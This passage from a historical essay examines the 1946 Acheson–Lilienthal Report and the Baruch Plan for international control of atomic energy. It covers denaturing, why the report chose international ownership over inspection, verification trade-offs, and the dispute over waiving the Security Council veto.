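The uranium next enters one of the Authority's production plants. In a reactor like those at Hanford, some of the uranium-238 becomes plutonium, which the Authority's workers extract. The reactor also produces a lot of heat. The Hanford reactors ran too cool to generate electricity, so one of the Authority's first research tasks would be to design hotter ones. The Authority decides which countries get these plants, but the host country chooses the site within its borders. The host also takes the electricity as it leaves the plant, or takes steam and generates its own, and decides how to distribute the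 power.

The Authority would denature plutonium before releasing it. A government that wanted a power station would submit a design, and the Authority would check that nobody could easily convert the reactor to make bomb material. For example, the reactor should have no place to insert uranium or thorium, because neutrons would turn them into new fissile material. Iron or lead parts that the operators could not remove would help ensure this. If the design passed, the Authority would license the station and lease fuel to the government. The consultants wanted the Authority to deal with governments and not directly with private firms.

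The government, or a company it has chosen, physically holds the fuel for the first time, but the Authority still owns it. The Authority's engineers visit often, mainly to offer technical help, and can see what the operators are doing. The reactor gradually uses up the fuel, and the operators have to return to the Authority for more. The consultants expected that the Authority would not be able to license any such stations for several years, because it would first have to build up a stock of fuel.

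The Authority would also have to look for secret mines and plants. The consultants expected it to need systematic, large-scale inspection only for raw materials, because a programme running from mine to bomb would be too big to hide. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court. If that body found the evidence adequate, it could ask the country to let the Authority in. The consultants suggested this tentatively and did not say what would happen if the country refused.

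### Weapons research and the moving line

Although the Authority was supposed to rid the world of atomic weapons, it would also study atomic explosives, and no country would be allowed to do so. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that weapon design was in its infancy and that nobody knew what was possible. A ban on all research would be hard to enforce and would leave the Authority ignorant of the danger it was meant to control. The consultants wanted the Authority to be the first to know if someone found a way to make a bomb out of a material that everyone thought harmless.

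Such research would also spread knowledge of weapons among an international staff. The consultants accepted this because they believed lasting control was impossible while one country kept atomic secrets. They expected no such secrets to remain once the plan was in full operation.

The consultants gave the example of the plants at Oak Ridge, which were so large and used so much power that a secret enrichment plant was hard to imagine. They thought enrichment would probably always require plants like these but warned that this was "not a law of nature". They were right to be cautious, because the gas centrifuges that later replaced gaseous diffusion use far less power and fit into much smaller buildings.

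The Authority would have to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous activities, because a discovery might show that a licensed activity was dangerous, or that the Authority could safely hand one of its own activities to nations. The consultants said that no agency deserved confidence unless it was qualified to make these judgments.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* did not settle who would decide whether to reclassify an activity as safe or dangerous. It proposed that the Authority's charter, its founding treaty, name the activities that were clearly dangerous and those that were clearly safe. For cases in between, some changes might need the approval of individual nations, some might need only that of a UN body such as the Security Council, and the Authority might decide others itself. If every nation had to agree, or if the Council decided and its permanent members kept their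 veto, one country could protect an activity that had become dangerous. If the Authority decided alone, it could take away a reactor that a country had paid for and come to depend on. The report raised the question of how the Authority might withdraw an activity from national hands, but left the answer to the negotiators.

### Denaturing

Denaturing mattered because it let the consultants offer countries their own power stations. A country that seized denatured fuel could not remove the added isotope by ordinary chemistry, so it would need an isotope-separation plant to make a good bomb from it.

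The consultants thought that no method then known could make an effective explosive out of denatured material. They said that a government that diverted the fuel from a large power station would have to shut down the reactor, clean the radioactive waste out of the fuel, remove the denaturant and build plants to make weapons. They estimated that it might take two or three years to produce a small number of bombs. But they did not think it impossible in principle that better bomb designs would one day make denatured material usable.

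The Acheson-Lilienthal Report did not name the denaturant, because its identity was secret. Readers wondered how it worked and how much protection it gave, and some evidently thought it solved the whole problem. Groves called together twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, to clear this up. The State Department (1946) released their statement on 9 April, less than two weeks after it published the report.

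The twelve wrote that denaturing could not provide adequate safety by itself and that the report had never claimed it could. They estimated that a country would need one to three years to build separation plants and process enough material for a significant number of bombs, or only some months if it already had the plants. They therefore warned against counting on even one year unless there was good reason to believe that no such plants existed. They also disclosed that for some materials denaturing would not entirely rule out atomic weapons but would "reduce their effectiveness by a large factor". They still expected denaturing to help as part of the wider plan. When Baruch presented that plan in June, he said the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

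The secret reason for the hope was a wartime setback. Jones (2018), in *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that Los Alamos had first planned a plutonium bomb in which a gun fired one piece of plutonium into another. In the spring of 1944 its scientists tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it contained a second isotope, plutonium-240, whose nuclei often split on their own and release neutrons. A gun brings the pieces together fairly slowly, so a stray neutron would start the chain reaction too early, and the bomb would blow itself apart before most of the plutonium had split. The laboratory abandoned the design that July and turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze the plutonium much faster. After the war it seemed to follow that extra plutonium-240 would spoil an implosion bomb too.

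An implosion bomb still produces a minimum explosion even if the chain reaction starts at the worst possible moment. In 1976 a research team that was led by the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and included Jones found declassified memoranda from 1945 that put this minimum at about one kiloton (the energy of a thousand tons of TNT) for the Nagasaki design. Jones calculates that such a bomb would have about 30 per cent of the lethal area of the one that destroyed Hiroshima.

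The American government had known for years that the protection was weak. In 1962 it exploded a bomb made with plutonium from reactor fuel, but it did not disclose this until 1977. In 1970 J. Carson Mark, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, warned that people had "dangerously exaggerated" the protection that plutonium-240 gave. When officials learned in November 1976 that Wohlstetter was about to publish, they first tried to reclassify the information, then arranged briefings at which Mark and Robert Selden, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, explained that plutonium from power reactors could be used in weapons. On his last slide, Selden called the idea of denatured plutonium "fallacious".

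Some people in the nuclear industry still disagree. Jones, who wrote his book to refute them, cites Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who accepted that such plutonium could explode but argued that it was so difficult to use that no country would bother. Jones replies that a country might well use it if that was what it could get quickly. For the plan of 1946, the minimum explosion matters more than which kind of plutonium a government would prefer, because the consultants were counting on a country needing years to separate the isotopes, and a country content with a cruder bomb could skip that step.

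The idea has held up better for uranium. Most power stations now run on uranium that contains only a few per cent uranium-235, too dilute for a bomb, and a country would need an enrichment plant to concentrate it. Under the plan, only the Authority would have had such plants. But the rest of the fuel is uranium-238, so a licensed station using denatured uranium would have made plutonium as it ran, even if its operators inserted nothing else.

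If countries had adopted the plan, the Authority would probably have discovered the weakness of denatured plutonium through its own weapons research. It would then have had to move large power reactors to the dangerous side of the line and take them over, or supervise them much more closely than the consultants had intended. Governments might have owned many of them by then. The rule for redrawing the line allowed for such a discovery, but the result would have been close to the complete monopoly the consultants thought nations would not tolerate.

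### The balance of plants between countries

The Authority would have no significant army, and the consultants assumed that it could not defend a plant against the host country. They thought a UN guard would be little more than a token. They relied for protection on spreading the plants around the world. If one country seized the plants and stockpiles on its territory, other countries would have similar ones on theirs and would not fall behind.

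In 1946 the dangerous facilities at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States. The consultants conceded that other countries had no security against atomic attack except American goodwill or whatever bombs they could build in secret. Those countries would feel safer only when the Authority had put the same kinds of facilities inside their borders too. The consultants wanted the charter to include a systematic plan for distributing the production plants among countries on strategic grounds. The licensed power stations could go wherever they were most useful, perhaps through competitive bids. A country with plenty of coal or water power would bid low, and one with few alternatives would bid more.

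The plan thus called for plants that could make bomb material in countries that had none, presumably including the Soviet Union. To limit the danger, the Authority would design the plants to be as hard as possible to misuse. It would keep stockpiles as small as was economically sensible and store the material in denatured or dilute form where it could.

The consultants thought that under these conditions a country that seized a plant would need a year or more to make enough weapons to significantly affect a war, and that the seizure would be unmistakable. They thought it very important that signals be "clear, simple, and vivid", because the public would have to react to them.

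The estimate of a year's warning assumed that the country had not secretly prepared the other parts of a bomb, that stocks were small, and that denaturing worked. The warning was also useful only if other governments acted on it. They could go to war, or they could take over the plants on their own soil and start making bombs. The second course would restart the arms race, though from a more equal position than in 1946. The consultants wanted countries to be reasonably secure even if the whole system collapsed, and their main provision for that was balancing the plants among countries.

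The plan required the United States to give up its lead in atomic energy. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* told American readers that some plants would always remain in the country, so the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan broke down during the transition. Once the balance among nations was complete, the United States would have no marked advantage in either plants or knowledge.

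### What the consultants left undecided

The consultants did not draft a charter. They thought answers to many of the remaining questions would be worth little unless they came out of international negotiation. They left open how the Authority would pay a country for its ore, which mines it would work when there was more uranium than it needed, who would finance it at the start, and what it would charge for power. Closing a mine or siting a reactor elsewhere could affect a whole national economy.

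The Acheson-Lilienthal Report said little about who would run the Atomic Development Authority. It called for an international staff and suggested that a UN body, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the Authority roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. It proposed no voting rules and no punishment for a country that broke the agreement. According to the Department of Energy, the report deliberately avoided the subject of penalties so as not to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch later added them.

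Once the plan was in full operation, no nation would legally own atomic weapons, fissile material or the plants to make it. The consultants wrote that the United States would have to stop each physical part of its monopoly, including the bombs, hand it over or see it matched elsewhere. Their most sensitive omission was whether the Authority would dismantle the American bombs or keep them. They left the timetable to negotiation.

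Acheson's committee pointed out this gap in its letter to Byrnes accompanying the report. The committee wrote that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage under the plan, but not when it proposed the plan and not necessarily when the Authority began work. The American government would choose the date itself, in light of "all the facts of the world situation".

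## Why the 1946 report chose ownership over inspection

After Hiroshima, many people wanted to outlaw the bomb, and most of those who asked how to enforce a ban thought of inspectors. *International Control of the Atomic Bomb*, an early proposal, called for scientists of different nationalities to supervise the daily work at every plant that produced atomic energy. It said that if governments also destroyed the existing bombs, the world might again "breathe as easily" as it had before 6 August 1945.

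The five consultants spent their first weeks looking for a way to make inspection work, then gave up. Barnard and colleagues concluded unanimously that there was "no prospect of security" in an agreement to outlaw atomic weapons if inspectors were the only means of enforcing it. They rejected inspection as the main safeguard over plants that nations owned and ran, but still thought any system would need some inspection and wanted to reduce the job to a size that inspectors could manage.

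### The case against inspection

Power stations and bombs need much of the same equipment, so under a treaty that banned only bombs, a country could openly mine uranium, enrich it and produce plutonium. It would break the treaty only when it diverted the material to weapons. Until then, inspectors would see much the same plant whether the government wanted electricity or bombs. To judge its intentions, they would have to rely largely on what the government told them.

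The consultants took technical advice from a Manhattan Project committee on inspection, chaired by the engineer Manson Benedict. This convinced them that inspectors would have to watch every stage of every route from the mine to the weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. The inspectors would also have to know as much about each plant as the people who ran it. Barnard and colleagues doubted that an agency that only carried out inspections could maintain that knowledge. If it did no research of its own, it would fall behind, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for kinds of factory they had never heard of.

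The consultants thought the human problems of inspection were worse. They cited an estimate that a single gaseous-diffusion plant in national hands would need 300 inspectors. These foreign inspectors would check people of every rank as well as meters and accounts, keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working, and see industrial secrets. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else. They also expected that some officials would obstruct, threaten or bribe inspectors, or be accused of it, and that each incident would become a quarrel between governments.

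The consultants also doubted that good scientists would work as inspectors. Inspectors would spend their careers auditing and looking for bad faith, with a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". Such work might attract the sort of man who had joined Prohibition enforcement squads. This was their weakest argument, because it was a guess about recruitment, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has since kept a permanent staff of inspectors.

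The consultants were most concerned about rivalry between nations. If each country could lawfully build plants that were a short step from a bomb, each would watch its neighbours' plants with suspicion. A government that feared a rival was cheating would have a strong reason to start secret work itself, even if it had signed the treaty in good faith. The consultants also thought countries would compete for uranium more fiercely than they already did for oil. More inspectors would not remove these pressures, because the plants that caused them would be legal under the treaty.

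### An example with 100 plants

An invented example shows how hard it could be to tell honest plants from dishonest ones, a difficulty the consultants did not quantify. Suppose nations lawfully run 100 atomic plants, one of which is diverting material to a bomb. The inspectors catch a diversion 90 per cent of the time. They also raise a false alarm at 5 per cent of honest plants, perhaps because some uranium has stuck to the pipes and the accounts do not balance.

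| Plants | Number | Chance of an alarm | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting material | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Honest | 99 | 5% | 4.95 |
| Total | 100 | | 5.85 |

Only 0.9 of the 5.85 expected alarms, about 15 per cent, are real. When an alarm sounds, the accused country is probably innocent, even though the inspectors are right about the great majority of plants. Other governments would hesitate to go to war, or even to start building their own bombs, on evidence like that. The guilty country could also give the same explanation about the pipes as the honest ones.

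Inspectors could check the failed plants again. If the errors in the two inspections were independent, about 77 per cent of the plants that failed both would be diverting material. But an innocent plant whose pipes hold back uranium will probably fail twice for the same reason. The high share of false alarms also depends on cheating being rare. If ten of the 100 plants were diverting material, two-thirds of the alarms from a single inspection would be real.

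False alarms would also make honest governments less willing to sign. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a higher chance of false alarms makes a deal harder to sustain, because a country that keeps the rules may be punished anyway.

### How ownership changes the question

If only the Authority may run dangerous plants, any such plant run by a country is a violation. An inspector who finds a national plutonium reactor therefore does not have to establish what the plutonium is for. Barnard and colleagues called such a violation a "red light", and they counted any interference with an Authority plant as another.

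There would still be false alarms. Someone might report a large factory for using a suspicious amount of electricity when it was only making aluminium. But a visit would usually settle the matter, since inspectors can tell an aluminium works from an enrichment plant once they are inside. If national enrichment plants were lawful, inspectors could visit one and still not know what its owner planned to do with it later.

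A complete ban on atomic energy would give an equally clear signal of a violation, but it would also rule out all peaceful uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes this as a general dilemma in which states want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian value. Between the world wars, for example, the great powers failed to limit their armies and air forces, partly because a country could quickly convert civilian aircraft and vehicles to military use. Coe and Vaynman observe that the powers could have banned motor vehicles altogether, which would have been easy to verify but would have ruined their economies. The consultants hoped that international ownership would make violations as obvious as a complete ban would, while still letting countries get electricity from atomic energy.

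The consultants saw two further advantages in ownership. First, the Authority could design its plants to be easy to audit. It might leave a uranium deposit unmined if the output would be hard to account for, and choose between enrichment methods on the same basis. A national operator would have little reason to do either. Second, the Authority's research would keep its staff up to date and give them more interesting work than policing. The consultants compared the field to air transport, a growing industry that attracted able young people.

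It also made sense to concentrate on mines and production plants. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are usually large, few, slow and hard to disguise, while weapons work is small and quick, and a country can pass it off as testing ordinary explosives at one of its many military bases. An agreement that left the material in national hands would therefore need far more intrusive inspection. AI presents the same choice between ownership and inspection, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect verification to be harder, and control of the supply chain more disruptive to industry, than for atomic energy.

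### The problems that remained

The Authority would still have to find hidden plants. When Acheson's committee first saw the plan, Conant and Groves objected that it put too little emphasis on inspection. Barnard and colleagues admitted that camouflage or a remote site could make a single illegal plant much harder to detect, but they relied on a whole bomb programme being large enough to notice. They also suggested that the Authority use its work in the power industry to learn where large amounts of electricity were going, since enrichment needed so much.

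This was reasonable for plants the size of Oak Ridge, but became less so as the technology shrank. Coe and Vaynman recount that Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States before the 1991 Gulf War and went on concealing parts of it for years. Investigators learned of those parts only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Ownership makes a hidden plant conclusive evidence of a violation once it is discovered, but does much less to help anyone find it.

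The Authority would also have to guard against its own staff. The 99 honest plants in the example would now belong to the Authority, but a host government might still bribe the operators or place its own people among them. Auditors would have to look for small losses of material, as they would in a national plant, but the operators would be on their side unless the host had won them over.

Ownership would also put great power in one organisation. Corrupting an inspectorate would make its inspectors miss things, but a government that gained control of the Authority would have influence over the world's uranium and production plants, and over the only lawful research on atomic explosives. Barnard and colleagues limited the Authority's monopoly partly for this reason, and they wanted governments to be thoroughly informed about what it was doing. They did not explain what a government should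 do if it concluded that the Authority was working for its enemies.

Finally, the plan would bring in foreigners, whose presence the consultants had considered a major objection to inspection. The Authority's miners, engineers and geologists would live and work in countries that had good reasons to keep strangers out. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman cite a secret American paper from 1963 on how Soviet leaders saw inspection. It reported a "fundamental objection" to another source of authority on Soviet soil, outside their control and set up to limit what they could do. The paper was about inspectors, but an organisation that owned mines and power plants would have been a much larger intrusion of the same kind.

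### The trade-off between transparency and security

A country may refuse inspection even when it has nothing illegal to hide. Coe and Vaynman explain this with a model in which one country might secretly arm and another monitors it. The monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating, but it may also reveal things that would help the monitoring country in a war, such as the location of air defences or the weakness of an army.

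The first requirement sets a minimum level of monitoring. In a slightly simplified notation, the country will not cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of trying to arm, λ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and G is what the country gains by being armed rather than punished. S is the largest reward the other side can offer for keeping the deal, τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt, and δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost. The left-hand side is the expected loss of the reward, which the country forfeits if it succeeds and reveals its weapon, or if it fails and the monitors catch it. Better monitoring raises τ and makes cheating less attractive.

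The second requirement sets a maximum on how much monitoring can reveal. Above that maximum, the monitoring country would do better to use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If monitoring revealed only whether the monitored country was arming, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two sides could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

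Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of the two requirements conflicting. The office that had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes was also responsible for Saddam Hussein's personal security. Inspectors could not investigate the concealment without also learning about his security, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed inspections of that office and of his palaces, although it had suspended the programmes by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

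American officials had recognised the same problem early in the Cold War. A 1951 CIA estimate, which Coe and Vaynman quote, warned that more thorough inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to hide anything but would increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US".

Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that enters the country and tells the other side only whether that country is complying. The Authority would have been something like this. But Coe and Vaynman add that such a body works only if both sides believe it is impartial and free of the other side's spies. The CIA infiltrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. The Authority would have hired staff from many countries, and the Soviets could reasonably have expected some of the Americans to report to Washington.

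Ownership could have eased the trade-off at the production plants. The danger of letting foreigners in depends on what other secrets are nearby, and Barnard and colleagues expected the Authority to consider political conditions when deciding where to put its operations. It could have built a reactor in the Soviet Union far from the country's arsenals. Inspectors of a national programme would have had to go wherever the country had already built its plants, quite possibly inside military facilities.

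Ownership would have done little to reduce the need to search for uranium and hidden plants. The Authority's geologists would still have had to travel through the country, though Barnard and colleagues hoped that they would need less access as surveys ruled areas out. Control of raw materials was also to be the Authority's first task, so the geologists might arrive while the United States still had its bombs. Anything the geologists noticed about Soviet railways, factories and airfields would have been most useful to the United States, the only country that could attack them with atomic bombs. According to the American paper of 1963, the main Soviet worry about inspection was still that access to Soviet territory might reveal targets.

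The Americans who designed the plan disagreed about whether it could change this. McCloy suggested to Acheson's committee that it might help open up Soviet society. Acheson discouraged the idea because he did not think an atomic agreement could settle the deeper political conflict. Oppenheimer's view in *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1948) was closer to McCloy's. He wrote that control had always seemed to require people of many nationalities to work closely together. Most of those involved thought this would mean a reversal of Soviet policy, and they had hoped atomic energy would be the occasion for it. He also conceded that the peaceful benefits were years away and could not honestly be presented as urgent to countries that were hungry and in ruins.

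## Baruch's punishment clauses and the demand to waive the veto

In mid-March 1946, as Acheson's committee was sending its report to Byrnes, Truman asked Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UNAEC. Truman needed a negotiator whom Congress trusted. Two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve any treaty, and Congress was arguing over who should control atomic energy at home and how much information the government should release. Baruch had made a fortune in finance and advised presidents of both parties. Wu concludes that the administration hoped his standing would give it more freedom to negotiate.

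Before he had a plan, Baruch assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards, and no agreement of any kind without the consent of Congress. The committee's chairman promised to confirm him without a hearing only after Baruch had given this assurance.

### How Baruch won control of the policy

Baruch was annoyed that the State Department had published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. He feared that other countries would take it for American policy, which would reduce him to a "messenger boy". He was satisfied only after Truman and Byrnes assured him that his views would count, though he and Truman later gave different accounts of how much power this gave him. Truman had chosen Baruch to win over the Senate, so he could not easily have let him leave.

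Baruch took most of his advisers from business. John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt were investment bankers, Fred Searls was a mining engineer, and Herbert Swope was a former newspaper editor. Richard Tolman, who had been Groves's scientific adviser, did the same job for Baruch. Baruch also asked Acheson's committee and the five consultants to stay on. According to Wu, they declined, partly because they wanted to be free to speak out if they disagreed with him. Hancock had not wanted the consultants because he thought scientists carried the "inelasticity" of their own field into politics and negotiation.

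On 5 April Oppenheimer went over the report with members of the delegation at Baruch's home. Hancock noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer considered the plan "entirely incompatible with the present Russian system". Oppenheimer wanted the United States to make an honourable proposal to find out whether the Soviets were willing to cooperate. He also seemed confident that Americans would act quickly if a country broke the agreement. Hancock doubted this. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, yet the other countries had not prepared. He thought Americans would find it very hard to launch an atomic attack because some country had broken the rules, and he called this the crux of the issue.

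The consultants had assumed that the response to a violation would be war. While they were drafting, one of them imagined a dictator in "Ruritania" who sends soldiers to seize an atomic plant and needs about a year to build a bomb. The other countries get no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, so they go to war with ordinary weapons and bomb the plant first. None of this went into the report. Conant had warned the consultants at the start that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and one of them thought it would be presumptuous for technical advisers to discuss the subject.

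Baruch wanted penalties in the treaty. Acheson's committee and the consultants all opposed this when they met his delegation, apparently because they thought it politically unworkable at the time. Baruch's side replied that without penalties the plan was only a warning device, which Baruch estimated would give three months to a year of warning. Lilienthal agreed that it was a warning device, and he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable.

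For a time Baruch hoped to go beyond atomic control and outlaw war itself. On 24 May he wrote to Admiral William Leahy and six other senior commanders to ask for their views on how to do both. He had already suggested to Byrnes that the UNAEC might negotiate disarmament in all weapons. Byrnes told him that this would be "a serious mistake", and a senator advised him to "stick to his knitting". Wu suggests that the penalties may have been partly a substitute for this lost ambition. Among the military men, Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Spaatz of the air force favoured them. Their opinions did not affect the policy.

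Truman approved both the penalties and the removal of the veto over them. On 12 June, Baruch explained the plan to senators in a secret session, and they assured him that Congress would support it, according to the Truman Library (1946). When Baruch spoke two days later, Truman said he had not seen the speech but assumed it followed his directive, The Charlotte News (1946) reported.

### The two American texts compared

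Baruch took most of his plan from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. He kept the Authority, its monopoly on research into atomic explosives, the spreading of plants and stockpiles around the world, and the regular review of the line between safe and dangerous activities. The main differences between the report by Barnard and colleagues and the speech by Baruch are these:

| Matter | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan |
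|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority buys or leases the deposits and mines the ore itself | The Authority brings uranium and thorium under its "dominion"; the form of control varies with the deposit |
| Plants that make fissile material | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages them and owns what they produce |
| Private industry | Firms may do safe work; for reactors the Authority deals only with governments | Nations "and their citizens" may do safe work under licence |
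| Penalties | None | Penalties for five offences, to be fixed in the treaty |
| Veto | No voting rules | No veto over punishment |

"Dominion" was a vaguer word than ownership. A company or a government might have kept its mine while the Authority controlled what happened to the uranium. This arrangement would have disturbed business less, but it would have weakened the consultants' argument that any national mine would prove a violation. If some national mines were lawful, inspectors would again have to check whether a mine was declaring all its ore. Baruch himself called tight control of raw materials a keystone of the plan.

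Baruch also wanted "as little interference as may be" with existing private, corporate and state arrangements once the controls were in place. This differed from the report mostly in emphasis, since Acheson's committee had praised it for leaving national and private research as free as possible. The Department of Energy counts enforcement as Baruch's one major change, which is broadly right, although the looser wording on mines could have mattered a good deal in practice.

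Baruch said in the speech that before a country gave up "any winning weapons", it needed a guarantee of safety against biological and gas weapons too, and perhaps against war itself. This requirement, which was not in the report, looks like a remnant of his disarmament idea. He did not include it in the fourteen measures he formally submitted, but a suspicious listener could have taken it as one more condition the United States might set before giving up its bombs.

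### What the punishment clause said

Early in the speech Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of countries that broke the agreement. He was more careful in the actual proposal, where he said the treaty should set penalties "of as serious a nature as the nations may wish" and "as immediate and ...". This left the penalties themselves to negotiation. Later accounts often make the clause sound harsher. The Department of Energy, for example, says he asserted that violators would meet "immediate and certain" punishment, and leaves out "as possible".

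He named five offences:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- illegally possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one

He added that the United Nations could also hold individuals responsible, on the principles the Allies were then applying to German leaders at Nuremberg.

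The five offences on the list covered much more than building a bomb, and Wu observes that they included virtually every possible breach of the agreement. For instance, a government that expelled the Authority's geologists might be guilty of wilful interference. In a memorandum of 12 July, the American delegation classed all five offences as serious threats to peace and proposed that the Security Council decide how to respond.

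"There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch said, referring to agreements not to use atomic energy for destructive purposes. He stressed that he was concerned with the veto "only as it affects this particular problem". The five permanent members would lose the power to veto punishments for violating the atomic treaty but keep their veto over the Security Council's other business, including ordinary invasions and the admission of new members. The July memorandum added that the Authority would make its own administrative decisions and that the Council could treat enforcement of lesser rules as a procedural matter, which was not subject to the veto. The delegation argued that the exception for atomic violations left the principle of unanimity intact, because countries would accept the exception freely when they signed the treaty.

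Baruch did not say how many votes a punishment would need, but under the Council's usual rule it would be seven of the eleven. Suppose the Soviet Union seized one of the Authority's reactors and the Council voted nine to two for sanctions. The motion would pass under Baruch's clause, whereas under the Charter the Soviet vote alone would defeat it.

### The case for the clause

Baruch argued that a treaty is worth little if the country that breaks it can block the response. He pointed out that earlier attempts to renounce weapons without enforcement had failed, and said the public wanted "an international law with teeth in it". American officials also had a particular reason to expect a veto. The Soviet Union had used its veto often during the first months of the United Nations, and they thought any violator would probably be the Soviet Union or one of its allies.

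He also argued that there would be little time to respond to a violation. A country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only twelve months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," Baruch said. On this reasoning, the Authority's own plants made quick enforcement more necessary.

Hancock's worry about German rearmament also supports the clause. Governments that have promised to punish certain acts may find it harder to ignore them. The clause could not make governments willing to fight, but it would prevent them from using the lack of Council authorisation as an excuse.

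The clause applied to the United States as well. The Spectator (1946), a British weekly, noted approvingly that the Americans were willing to give up their own rights to the Authority, provided it had freedom of action. Only a year earlier, they had insisted on a veto in the Council. According to Wu, the Roosevelt and Truman administrations had not been prepared to let anyone order American troops into unknown future action without American consent, and did not believe Congress would allow it either. The senators who welcomed Baruch's plan were therefore accepting something quite new. But the United States was giving up less than it seemed to, because it could usually count on a majority of the Council.

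### If a great power broke the treaty

Acheson thought that the clause addressed a problem no voting rule could solve. On 2 November 1946 he spent three hours explaining his views to an adviser on the American delegation to the General Assembly, and Ross's *Memorandum of Conversation* records his argument. Acheson said that there was no marshal or sheriff to enforce the law on states, and that no sanction was automatic. Everybody in the United States, he said, had the Soviet Union in mind as a possible violator. If it broke the treaty, the signatories would split almost at once into a Soviet bloc and an American one, and there would be war. All that mattered was whether governments would act, and they would face that decision with or without a treaty. He called talk of enforcement "paper talk". He still thought there should be some system of enforcement, but he did not want to rely on it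 heavily.

Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, reached the same conclusion in a letter to Truman that July. He argued that the veto was irrelevant because, if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including declaring war. He objected more to the order in which the two sides would make concessions. Newspapers published the letter in September, and Time reported the public row that followed between Wallace and Baruch. The columnist Walter Lippmann also argued that punishing a great power meant war, however the Council voted.

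This objection is very strong when the violator is a great power. A Soviet veto would hardly stop other powers that were willing to fight the Soviet Union, and a vote of nine to two would not persuade them if they were unwilling. The objection is weaker when the violator is a small country with a powerful friend. If Poland had seized a plant and the Soviet Union had vetoed any response, other countries might have been willing to act against Poland but reluctant to do so without the Council's authority. The clause could have made a difference in that case, but the American argument was mainly about the Soviet Union.

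Baruch's delegation did not know what the punishment would consist of either. In August 1946, according to a State Department record, Hancock told a group of senior officers that the delegation had not decided whether any atomic bombs should exist under the plan. The problem seemed easier if there were none, but that left the question of how to deal with a violator, and Baruch wanted the military to help answer it. Even with the veto waived, punishing the Soviet Union by force without bombs would have meant fighting the largest army in Europe.

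The delegation also looked for a way around the Council. Article 51 of the Charter lets countries defend themselves against an armed attack without waiting for a vote, and the July memorandum suggested that the atomic treaty might define "armed attack" to include some of the steps that lead up to one. Other countries could then act against a violator whatever the Council decided, and the veto would matter much less. The suggestion came close to conceding Wallace's point. Acheson told Ross that by November Swope was "sick of" the whole question and Baruch's staff were trying to use Article 51 to escape from it.

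Some officials had wanted to leave enforcement until later. Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, advised Acheson that the talks should first settle what the Authority would do, and that it was unwise even to raise enforcement at that stage.

### The Soviet objection to the Council's majority

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, attacked the proposal to waive the veto in his reply of 19 June, saying that efforts to undermine unanimity in the Security Council were incompatible with the interests of the United Nations. In July he said that abandoning unanimity would be "wrong, and perhaps fatal".

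Without the veto, a Western majority on the Council would decide whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty and how to punish it, since Poland was the only other member that regularly took its side. Some of the offences were open to interpretation. If a Soviet official turned a geologist away from a military factory, for example, the Council might have to decide whether this was wilful interference. The United States would face the same rules, but most of the members judging it would be friendly. Baruch's assurance that the waiver covered only atomic matters did not resolve this problem, because those were the matters on which the Soviet Union most needed protection.

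Bernhard Bechhoefer, a former State Department official whom Wu cites, thought the clause let the Soviets oppose the American plan "for the wrong reason". They could defend the Charter, which the United States had helped to write, and say less about whether they would let foreigners run plants on Soviet soil.

In 1947 the Soviets proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Wu presents this as an opening that Baruch may have missed through stubbornness. Baruch can hardly be blamed, because he had left his post on 4 January (Truman, 1947, *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*). The offer was also limited to how the control body would carry out inspection, and the Council would have kept its veto over sanctions.

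### Whether Baruch meant the clause to be refused

It is reasonable to suspect that Baruch wrote the clause so that the Soviets would refuse it. He knew that penalties would conflict with the veto, and everyone who had designed the plan had advised against them. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control. A demand that the Soviets were sure to reject would have let Washington keep its bombs and blame Moscow for the failure.

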